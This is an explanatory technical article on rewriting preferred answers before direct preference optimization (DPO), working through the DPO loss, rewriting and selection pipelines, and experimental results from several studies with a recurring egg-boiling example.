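# Rewriting preferred answers before DPO training: methods, risks and measured gains

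## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and what rewriting changes

Developers first pre-train a large language model on a large amount of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate good answers to prompts. Usually, they then train it on preferences. For each prompt, they have two answers and a record of which is better, and they adjust the model to make answers like the better one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for this last stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

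Some developers rewrite the preferred answer before training, by hand or with another model, hoping to make the pair more instructive. Researchers disagree about whether and why this should work. Some think a better preferred answer makes a better pair. Others want the revision kept small, so that the two answers differ only where it matters. Sceptics object that nobody chose the rewritten answer over another, so the pair no longer records what people prefer.

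One small example recurs throughout. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. One answer says three minutes, which leaves the yolk liquid. The other says nine to ten, and a rater prefers it. A rewriter then edits the preferred answer. The new version keeps the correct time and improves the answer by adding a tip to put the egg in cold water afterwards so that it stops cooking. It also makes two purely stylistic changes, opening with cheerful praise for the question and setting everything out as a bullet list.

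### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Papers also call the preferred answer "chosen".

Either people or a model can judge such pairs. For the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), 17 models wrote the answers, and three to five annotators independently judged which answer in each pair was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The dataset keeps only the three annotations that agreed most closely, and excludes pairs where even those three differed too much. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 supplied the preferences. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used UltraFeedback as one of its baselines.

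The source of the answers matters. Text sampled from the model under training is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the developer samples both answers from the model just before DPO begins and asks people to label them. But they expected developers to reuse public datasets, and did so themselves. Their summarization pairs came from a different, similarly trained model, and their dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity they didn't know. For the dialogue data, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers so that DPO would at least start from a model more likely to produce such text.

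Strictly speaking, a rewritten answer is off-policy even if the rewriter changes only a few words. This is true even when a model rewrites its own draft, because the rewrite is conditioned on the draft as well as the user's prompt, while a normal answer is conditioned on the prompt alone. How much this matters in practice probably depends on how much of the draft survives.

### From a preference to a loss

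DPO rests on a model of how preferences arise. Suppose every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good it is as an answer to $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, then gives the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

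The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Raters would split evenly if the two egg answers had equal rewards, and 88% would pick the nine-minute answer if its reward were 2 points higher. Under this model, the strength of a preference determines how often raters agree, so a single label gives almost no information about that strength.

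Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to train a model on preferences, has two steps. The developer first trains a reward model to score answers as the raters would, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model taken before this stage, normally the SFT model. A constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

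Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The objective with the penalty has an exact solution, a formula for the ideal policy in terms of the reward, and one can turn this formula round to get the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels.

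What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. It measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer wins, with implicit rewards in place of true ones:

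$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset. The loss falls as the margin, the quantity inside the brackets, grows.

### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does with a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

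The square bracket gives the direction of the update. A gradient descent step pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front, $\sigma$(implicit reward of the rejected answer minus implicit reward of the preferred one), is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the push. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and close to 0 when it has a much lower one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

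At the first update, the model and the reference model are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for every answer and its logarithm is 0. The implicit reward therefore "starts at exactly 0" (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*), and every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ and a weight of 1/2. The egg pair has these values both before and after the rewriter adds the tip and the bullet list, and it would have them even if the rejected answer had said eight and a half minutes, a nearly harmless mistake.

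The values at other margins follow from the two formulas:

| Margin (preferred minus rejected) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Once the margin reaches 2, a pair's weight in the gradient is less than a quarter of its initial value. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, a margin of 2 means that the log-ratios of the two answers differ by 20. The odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one have then grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, roughly 485 million. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens (the word pieces in which a model writes), so if the whole change fell on a preferred answer of 100 tokens, each token would on average become only about 22% more probable. The margin can also widen while both answers become less probable, as long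 as the rejected one falls further, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out. The fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement.

None of these formulas accounts for how much better the preferred answer is. After the first step, the weight varies across pairs with the model's error, not with the size of the preference. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In one, the candidates are far apart in reward, and the model gives the right order a probability of about 50%. In the other, the candidates are almost tied, and the model gives the right order a probability of only 8%. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.92, so the almost tied pair gets the larger weight. The example concerns optimization problems rather than chat, but the arithmetic is the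 same. *MixDPO* (2026) traces a related limitation to $\beta$. Developers usually fix it at one value for all pairs, which treats every annotator as equally decisive about every prompt.

Developers who have graded preferences can still use them to select pairs before training starts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators rated the strength of each preference on four levels, and that the team used these ratings to discard pairs whose answers were too similar for DPO. The ratings don't change how the loss treats the remaining pairs.

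Standard DPO has no input for how strong a preference is, so it doesn't treat a much better rewrite as a stronger preference. A rewrite affects training only by changing which words the term in square brackets makes more likely, which in turn affects how quickly the margin grows in later steps. In the egg pair, the same weight of 1/2 applies to the cold-water tip, the cheerful opening and the bullets.

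*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) includes the strength of a preference in the loss. It subtracts from the margin an offset that grows with the difference between the two answers' quality scores. A pair with an offset of 2 starts at a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.5. With an offset of zero, the method is plain DPO.

### Four ways to get a new preferred answer

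Papers often don't distinguish between several operations that give a preference pair a better preferred answer. A result about one operation may not hold for another.

The simplest kind of rewriting is to edit the answer that won. At Meta, annotators picked the better of two answers and could then edit it directly or prompt the model to refine it. Some of the Llama 3 data therefore has three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. The egg rewrite is also an edit of a winning answer. Its starting text had beaten another answer in a real comparison, but the edited text had not.

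Rewriting can also start from the rejected answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sample one answer from the model they want to train and have a stronger model revise it. They use the original as the rejected answer and the revision as the preferred one, assuming that the revision is better without comparing the two. In the egg example, the rewriter would change "three minutes" to "nine to ten minutes" and could leave every other word alone. The method is meant to produce such nearly identical pairs. In their published example, GPT-4 Turbo revises a draft by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, correcting a count of Paris restaurants from two to three and keeping the outline. It also adds a remark on the city's fame as a culinary capital, which the user hadn't asked about.

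In a third operation, a stronger model answers the prompt without seeing the draft, and its answer becomes the preferred one. That answer might give nine to ten minutes and also discuss egg size and altitude. It may be as good as the same model's revision, or better, but the two answers in the pair differ in many ways at once. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a dataset like this as a control, on the same 32,000 prompts as their revised pairs, to separate the effect of using a stronger model from the effect of revising.

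The developer can also select answers instead of rewriting them. The model samples several answers, and a judge or a reward model picks the best as preferred and often the worst as rejected. Dong and colleagues used five samples per prompt for one of their baselines. All the text stays on-policy, but the preferred answer can't be better than the best sample. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) filter whole pairs instead, dropping a pair when a reward model scores the model's newly generated answer above the preferred one.

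Real pipelines mix these. Dong and colleagues' main method trains a "response improver" on 18,000 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo, so that it learns to bring the model's drafts closer to GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The improver then edits the current model's answers to new prompts. The rejected answer comes from the initial model, before any rounds of training, so from the second round on the pair doesn't contain the draft that the improver edited. Finally, a small scoring model keeps only pairs with a large gap in score. Editing, imitation of a stronger model and selection all contribute to the outcome, and the training objective was related to DPO but had no reference model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists selection, rewriting by annotators and on-policy sampling as separate techniques, but cites this pipeline to support a general point about the quality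 of preferred answers. The pipeline is reasonable support for that point, but weak evidence about editing in particular.

### How studies score the result

Most studies use another model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 Turbo model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Judge models tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. The correction can be large. In the figures that Dong and colleagues reproduce, it raises the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 15.8% to 30.2%. Rewriting often makes answers longer, so the raw win rate is a poor guide to whether the model learned anything from the rewrites. Controlling for length does not remove a judge model's bias toward bullet lists or a friendly tone.

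A reward model can replace the judge and give each answer a numerical score. Morimura and colleagues filtered the data with a small reward model of their own and graded the outcome with a larger public one, their "gold" standard, so that the same model wouldn't be used for both.

Benchmarks with known answers avoid questions of taste. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues relied mainly on MixEval-Hard, which draws hard questions from existing tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A judge model only has to check whether each answer matches the known one. They preferred it partly because it was cheap to run and partly because AlpacaEval 2 has no known answers against which to check the judge's verdict. "Nine to ten minutes" would score on such a test, but the bullet list and the cold-water tip would both earn nothing, so these benchmarks can miss real improvements as well as ignore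 false ones. In the same study, training on revised pairs gave better results on MixEval-Hard, while training on pairs of the model's own answers, labelled by a judge, gave better results on AlpacaEval 2.

Few studies use human raters. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call human judgments the best indicator of alignment with human preferences but left them out because of the expense. They relied instead on MixEval-Hard, which ranks models much as human voters do (a rank correlation of 0.96). Morimura and colleagues also left out human evaluation because of the expense. Rafailov and colleagues did use human raters, who preferred the DPO model's summaries to those of a rival method 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 47% of the time when the prompt simply asked for the better summary, and 54% when it also asked which one was more concise. With the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with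 individual people on 67% of these comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 65%.

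## The view that a better preferred answer makes a better pair

An annotator who compares two answers can only pick one of them. If both are mediocre, the preferred answer is mediocre too, and DPO pushes the model toward mediocre text. Several pipelines rewrite the preferred answer to try to avoid this.

### Pipelines that improve the preferred answer

Meta collected new preference annotations in each of six rounds of post-training, and editing was a routine part of that work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the editing step as a way to get annotators to improve the preferred answer further. The resulting ranking (edited, chosen, rejected) contains three possible pairs. With the egg question, the edited answer differs from the chosen one only by the cold-water tip, and from the rejected one by both the tip and the correct cooking time. The third pair, chosen over rejected, is the original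 comparison.

Dong and colleagues replace the annotator with their trained response improver because they assume that refining an answer is easier than writing a good one from scratch. In each round, a copy of the model writes 50,000 new prompts, each from three keywords, and the improver rewrites the current model's answers to them. The researchers filter the new pairs, add them to the earlier ones, and train the initial model again on the combined set. They also retrain the improver every round because the current model's drafts change as it gets better.

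Four rounds of training with the improver raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.4% to 32.1%. Training on the existing UltraFeedback pairs gave 22.0%, and four rounds of picking the best and worst of five samples gave 14.2%. In a smaller test where both methods used the same 20,000 prompts, one round with the improver reached 24.3% and one round of selection reached 9.2%. The 24.3% seems inconsistent with the main results, where the first round reached only 10.6% on more prompts. Only the improver had learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of bringing in better text from outside.

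One of their ablations is evidence against the simplest version of the view. GPT-4 Turbo's answers were presumably the best text in the pipeline. Yet using them directly as preferred answers, with the initial model's answers as rejected ones, raised the win rate to only 11.6%, while plain SFT on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers reached 20.1%. Dong and colleagues suspected that a mismatch between the two sources of text was the cause. They got 24.6% by fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers first and then pairing those answers with the fine-tuned model's output.

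CuratorKIT, an open-source Python library for preparing training data, rewrites only the preferred answers that fail a test (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). A judge model scores each preferred answer on dimensions such as helpfulness, truthfulness and depth, and the answer passes if its mean score reaches a threshold, typically 0.7. If it fails, a component called RewardRefiner looks up the lowest-scoring dimension and the judge's note on what was weak, then prompts the generating model only once to fix that weakness. The same judge scores the rewrite. If the rewrite passes, it becomes the new preferred answer, and the rejected answer stays unchanged. For example, a correct but terse answer about eggs might score well on truthfulness and badly on depth, and the rewrite could add the cold-water tip.

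The library also requires the rejected answer to score below the threshold and drops the pair if both answers pass. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reason that rewriting can't fix a lack of contrast, although a better preferred answer would surely widen the gap a little. In their tests, the library's recovery steps, which include RewardRefiner, yielded 24% to 53% more accepted samples than plain filtering. Their only training test was fine-tuning on question-answer data, and they report no DPO run. CuratorKIT therefore shows that developers believe in this kind of rewriting, but not that it helps DPO.

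### Why good answers have to appear in the data

Pan and colleagues supply a theory for this practice, and their first result concerns coverage. The DPO loss contains only the log-probabilities of the answers in the data, so a gradient step has no direct effect on an excellent answer that occurs in no pair. Even with perfectly accurate labels, a dataset of mediocre pairs gives the model no direct push toward anything better. A rewriter can add the better answer to the data.

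DPO directly pushes up the probability of an answer in the data if the answer beats its competitors more often than the current model predicts, and pushes it down if the answer wins less often than predicted. A rewrite that appears only as a preferred answer wins all its comparisons, while the model's predicted chance of a win is always below 1, so the direct push on the rewrite is always upward.

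The proof assumes that the probability of each answer can change independently. In a neural network, all answers share the same parameters, so changing the probability of one changes the probability of others. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove nearly the same theorem, and when they trained on a single pair, an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. An answer missing from the data may therefore become more likely when the data contains similar answers. The theorem is a good reason to include strong answers in the data, but it doesn't prove that DPO can never reach answers outside the data.

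### What the model converges to

Pan and colleagues' second result describes the model that would minimize the DPO loss. For a given prompt $x$, suppose that preferred answers are drawn from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected answers are drawn independently from a distribution $\pi_l$. Pan and colleagues derive the formula for this model with a functional derivative, but a shorter argument gives the same formula.

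Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ as preferred and $b$ as rejected with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. If $m$ is the margin of $a$ over $b$ (the difference between their implicit rewards), these two cases contribute

$$-\,\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)\,\log\sigma(m)\;-\;\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

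$$m = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}.$$

One choice of implicit reward satisfies this equation for every $a$ and $b$ at once, namely $\log\big(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)\big)$ plus a constant. Since the implicit reward is also $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

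The optimum favours whatever occurs more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. The argument holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false.

Pan and colleagues note that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel in the formula and the optimum is exactly $\pi_w$. DPO then amounts to imitating the preferred answers, and they consider it unreasonable to expect a model much better than those answers. They also argue from the formula that the rejected answers often matter little, because two sets that differ only in text the preferred distribution hardly ever produces lead to nearly the same optimum. In the egg example, it makes little difference whether the rejected answers say three minutes or thirty, because the preferred answers say neither. In support, they cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which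 the best of several samples worked about equally well when paired with the worst sample or with a random one.

The first lesson is less certain than the second. Developers seldom set $\beta$ to 1, and Pan and colleagues used 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. An answer twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones then has its reference probability multiplied by 1,024 before normalization. With an exponent that large, the optimum overshoots the preferred distribution in whatever direction separates it from the rejected one, so the formula does not in general limit the trained model to the quality of the preferred answers.

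The formula's assumptions also fit rewriting badly. If the preferred answer is a rewrite of the rejected one, the two aren't independent. And if a dataset has only one pair per prompt, the rewritten text never occurs as a rejected answer to that prompt, which makes the ratio infinite. Real training stops long before reaching such an optimum. The formula is useful for predicting the direction in which DPO pushes the model, but much less useful for predicting where the model will end up.

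### When DPO comes close to imitation

Pan and colleagues also analyze a setting that resembles many rewriting pipelines. The preferred answers are good and stay fixed, while the current model generates new rejected answers throughout training. Early on, the weight on every pair is close to 1/2, so the expected gradient is roughly

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

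The second expectation is zero. The rejected answers are sampled from $\pi_\theta$, so the expectation equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the gradient of $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. Lowering the log-probability of answers sampled from the model therefore has no effect on average. This leaves the gradient of SFT on the preferred answers, scaled by $\beta/2$. The next term in the expansion adds a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.

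Experiments support this fairly well. Pan and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, and compared online DPO of this kind with continued SFT on the same preferred answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6% with online DPO and to 35.8% with SFT. SFT produced about 93% of the gain without any rejected answers. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% with online DPO and 18.7% with SFT.

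If the result carries over to rewriting, a developer who has good rewrites of the model's own drafts could skip the pairs and fine-tune on the rewrites. But the approximation is only good while margins are small, and it assumes new rejected samples at every step, while many pipelines sample the drafts once before training. Dong and colleagues ran an ablation close to the theorem's setting, pairing GPT-4 Turbo's answers with the initial model's own, and it performed much worse than SFT. Their training objective was related to DPO but not identical, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

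### Experiments with graded answers

In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues varied the quality of each side of the pair separately. For 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they gathered five answers per prompt from several sources, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and sorted them into best, high, medium, low and worst tiers. They then trained the Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO on different combinations of tiers, averaging three runs for each. The gap in the table is the difference between the two tiers' mean reward scores.

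| Preferred tier | Rejected tier | Gap in mean reward score | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6% |

When the rejected answer is the worst one, raising the preferred answer from low to best adds 10.7 points to the win rate. When the preferred answer is the best one, the win rate stays between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer is rejected. In the first four rows, the gap between the two answers grows along with the preferred answer's quality, so those rows alone can't show which of the two explains the gain. But best-over-high pairs have less than half the gap of high-over-worst pairs, and their win rate is 2.7 points higher.

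The same pattern appears more weakly on Open Assistant 2. Better preferred answers raised the win rate from 15.2% to 20.9%, while changing the rejected answers moved it between 19.2% and 20.9%. Every version of DPO on that dataset also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow explicit formatting and length instructions.

Pan and colleagues then built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to control the gap directly. At almost equal gaps, better preferred answers added 8.7 points when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. To isolate the gap's effect, they kept the preferred answers the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the mean gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so 0.8 points corresponds to six or seven verdicts by the judge model.

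Even in this study, the source of an answer matters as well as its quality score. For 10% of the prompts, Pan and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and took the one with the highest reward score. If it scored higher than the preferred answer, it became the new preferred answer and the old one became the rejected answer. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected answer. This raised the win rate of the best-over-low dataset from 34.5% to 39.4%, a bigger change than any swap of the rejected tier had produced. With weaker preferred answers, the same step added only about 2 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies quality that is already there.

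The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about rewriting is that Pan and colleagues raised quality by selecting a different answer, often from a different model, rather than by editing one. Moving from the low tier to the best one therefore changes length, style and content all at once. An edit usually keeps most of the original text and may raise the score much less, so the 10.7 points are a poor estimate of what an editor could add.

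The definition of quality is also a concern, because a reward model assigned the tiers and a judge model decided the win rates. If both give higher scores to the same surface features, part of the rise comes from those features. Pan and colleagues defend using the reward model because, in their comparison, the data it selected produced a better DPO model than the data selected by a judge model. Some gains also appear on other tests. From the low tier to the best tier, scores rose from 56.1 to 62.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 61.4 to 64.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and IFEval each improved by only about one point.

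### Gains from pairs of weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to this view in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the "delta", even when the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes. SFT on such answers would do nothing or cause harm, but preference training can still teach the model to write better answers than the preferred ones.

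Geng and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with an artificial example in which the "quality" of an answer was its number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 of them on average. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, at which point almost every word was a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The formula for the optimum predicts this overshoot at small $\beta$. The example also shows that the model will extrapolate a formatting habit as readily as a real improvement.

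Their main experiment replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. The original recipe takes answers from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B for all the preferred answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for all the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model was better, so no judge compared the answers. GPT-4o rated the preferred answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 in the original data.

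| Training data for the Tülu 3 SFT model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model before DPO) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, almost the same as the model it helped to improve. The 1.5B model averages only 45.8, but using its answers as the preferred ones still produced a gain of 2.1 points.

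Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers also mattered, but once they matched the Tülu model's own level, making them better added little. Answers from the 1.5B model, which is far weaker than the Tülu model, improved results less than their gap would predict. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a stronger model, and SFT on the 72B model's answers improved results less than DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model.

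Training the Tülu model to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or the 14B model made it worse than before, and both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are far better than those of the model being trained, making the rejected one less likely suppresses good behaviour. The same risk may apply if a developer polishes an excellent answer from a much stronger model and uses the unpolished version as the rejected answer.

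They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher's labels and away from the worse one's, and the useful part of the signal is

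$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\,(1-\alpha_0^2).$$

This is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however bad both are, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The teachers' errors add noise, but in a high-dimensional space they are nearly at right angles to the student's errors, so they rarely make the student's mistakes worse as long as training stops in time. A rewriter's habits may do more harm than random errors because they can point in the same direction as the model's errors, as when the model already overuses bullet lists and the rewriter adds more to every answer.

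Later work supports the importance of contrast but not a simple rule. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, calls high contrast between the two answers critical for gains from DPO. The Olmo team combined pairs built on the delta learning recipe with pairs judged by a GPT model, and found that the gains from the two kinds complemented each other. For the judged pairs, the team made the rejected answers worse, whereas rewriting aims to make the preferred ones better. The new pairs clearly outperformed the preference data from OLMo 2. Some of the contrast is in length, however. In about a fifth of the pairs of each kind, the preferred answer is more than 500 tokens longer.

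*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports much weaker results with newer models. Across several experiments, training on pairs that preferred Qwen3 4B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's changed average benchmark scores by between −1.0% and +1.6%. With preferred answers from Qwen3 32B, the change was between −0.1% and +0.7%. The experiments include a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on the prompts of its original preference dataset, so a poor match between model and dataset doesn't explain the small gains. A large difference in size between the two models that write the answers is evidently not enough to produce a large gain.

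### Whether the findings conflict

Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues agree more about the gap than their headline findings suggest. Both find that a pair needs some contrast and that adding more eventually stops helping. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' datasets may all be past the point where Geng and colleagues saw gains level off, which would explain why widening them added so little. This is a guess, since the two teams scored answers on different scales. Both teams also find that a poor preferred answer limits how good the model becomes.

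The two studies' results differ once the preferred answers are as good as the model's own. In Geng and colleagues' study, the benefit of better answers levels off at that point, while in Pan and colleagues' study the win rate keeps rising up to the top of the five tiers. It is unclear where the Tülu model's own answers would fall among those tiers, so much of the rise might occur below its level. The choice of benchmark could also contribute, because Pan and colleagues saw their largest gains on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged eleven tests. But training on the weak Qwen pairs also worked well on AlpacaEval 2, with a score of 36.1 compared with 36.5 for best over worst, although the two studies used different prompts and settings.

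The preferred answers don't set a ceiling on how good the trained model can be. Geng and colleagues improved a model with preferred answers that were plainly worse than its own, and the formula of Pan and colleagues doesn't imply a ceiling at the values of $\beta$ that developers use.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the source of the rejected answers. If they come from the model in training, the updates away from them cancel out on average, and the preferred answers supply nearly all of the signal. If they come from a weaker model, the updates away from them also provide a signal. Geng and colleagues tested nearly the reverse of online DPO by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. SFT on its own answers lowered the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 62.7, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.3. The model could learn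 very little from imitating its own answers, so this small gain must have come mainly from the rejected ones.

The value of a rewrite should therefore depend on the pair it goes into. When a developer rewrites the model's own draft and keeps the draft as the rejected answer, the quality of the rewrite should matter a lot, and SFT on the rewrites is a strong alternative to DPO. When the preferred answer is already clearly better than the rejected one and as good as what the model would write, the results of Geng and colleagues suggest that polishing it adds little. The egg pair is an example if the model already knows the right cooking time. Rewriting can help most when the preferred answer is worse than what the model would write. The filter that Morimura and colleagues proposed discards such pairs, but a rewriter could repair them and keep the prompt.

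## The view that the revision should be small

A rewriter can repair a weak answer by changing one number or replacing the whole text. Advocates of small revisions want to change as little as possible. They think the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matters more than the preferred answer's quality, because the model learns from that difference.

### The credit-assignment problem

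Suppose two people answer the egg question independently. One writes a single blunt sentence with the wrong time, three minutes. The other writes a friendly bulleted answer, four times as long, with the right time. A rater picks the second answer because its time is right, but the label doesn't record that reason. The loss depends only on the total log-probability of each answer, so DPO promotes the friendliness, the bullets and the length along with the time. Working out which part earned the preference is called credit assignment, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that irrelevant differences make it hard. They cite the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs two replies to the same Reddit post, as an example of loosely matched data.

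Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, split the difference $Y$ between two answers into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the behaviour that people really prefer, such as giving the right time. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, the features that tend to accompany preferred answers but play no part in the judgment, such as frequent use of certain words. $Y_n$ is random variation in how people phrase the same thing. Random variation favours neither side, so it averages out over enough pairs and only increases the amount of data needed for training. Adding more of the same data doesn't remove shallow bias, because it favours the same side throughout the dataset.

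Irrelevant differences are common. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs, for several common kinds of preference data. They counted a difference as desired if it concerned a quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness and favoured the preferred answer. In the best of these datasets, only 43% of the differences were desired.

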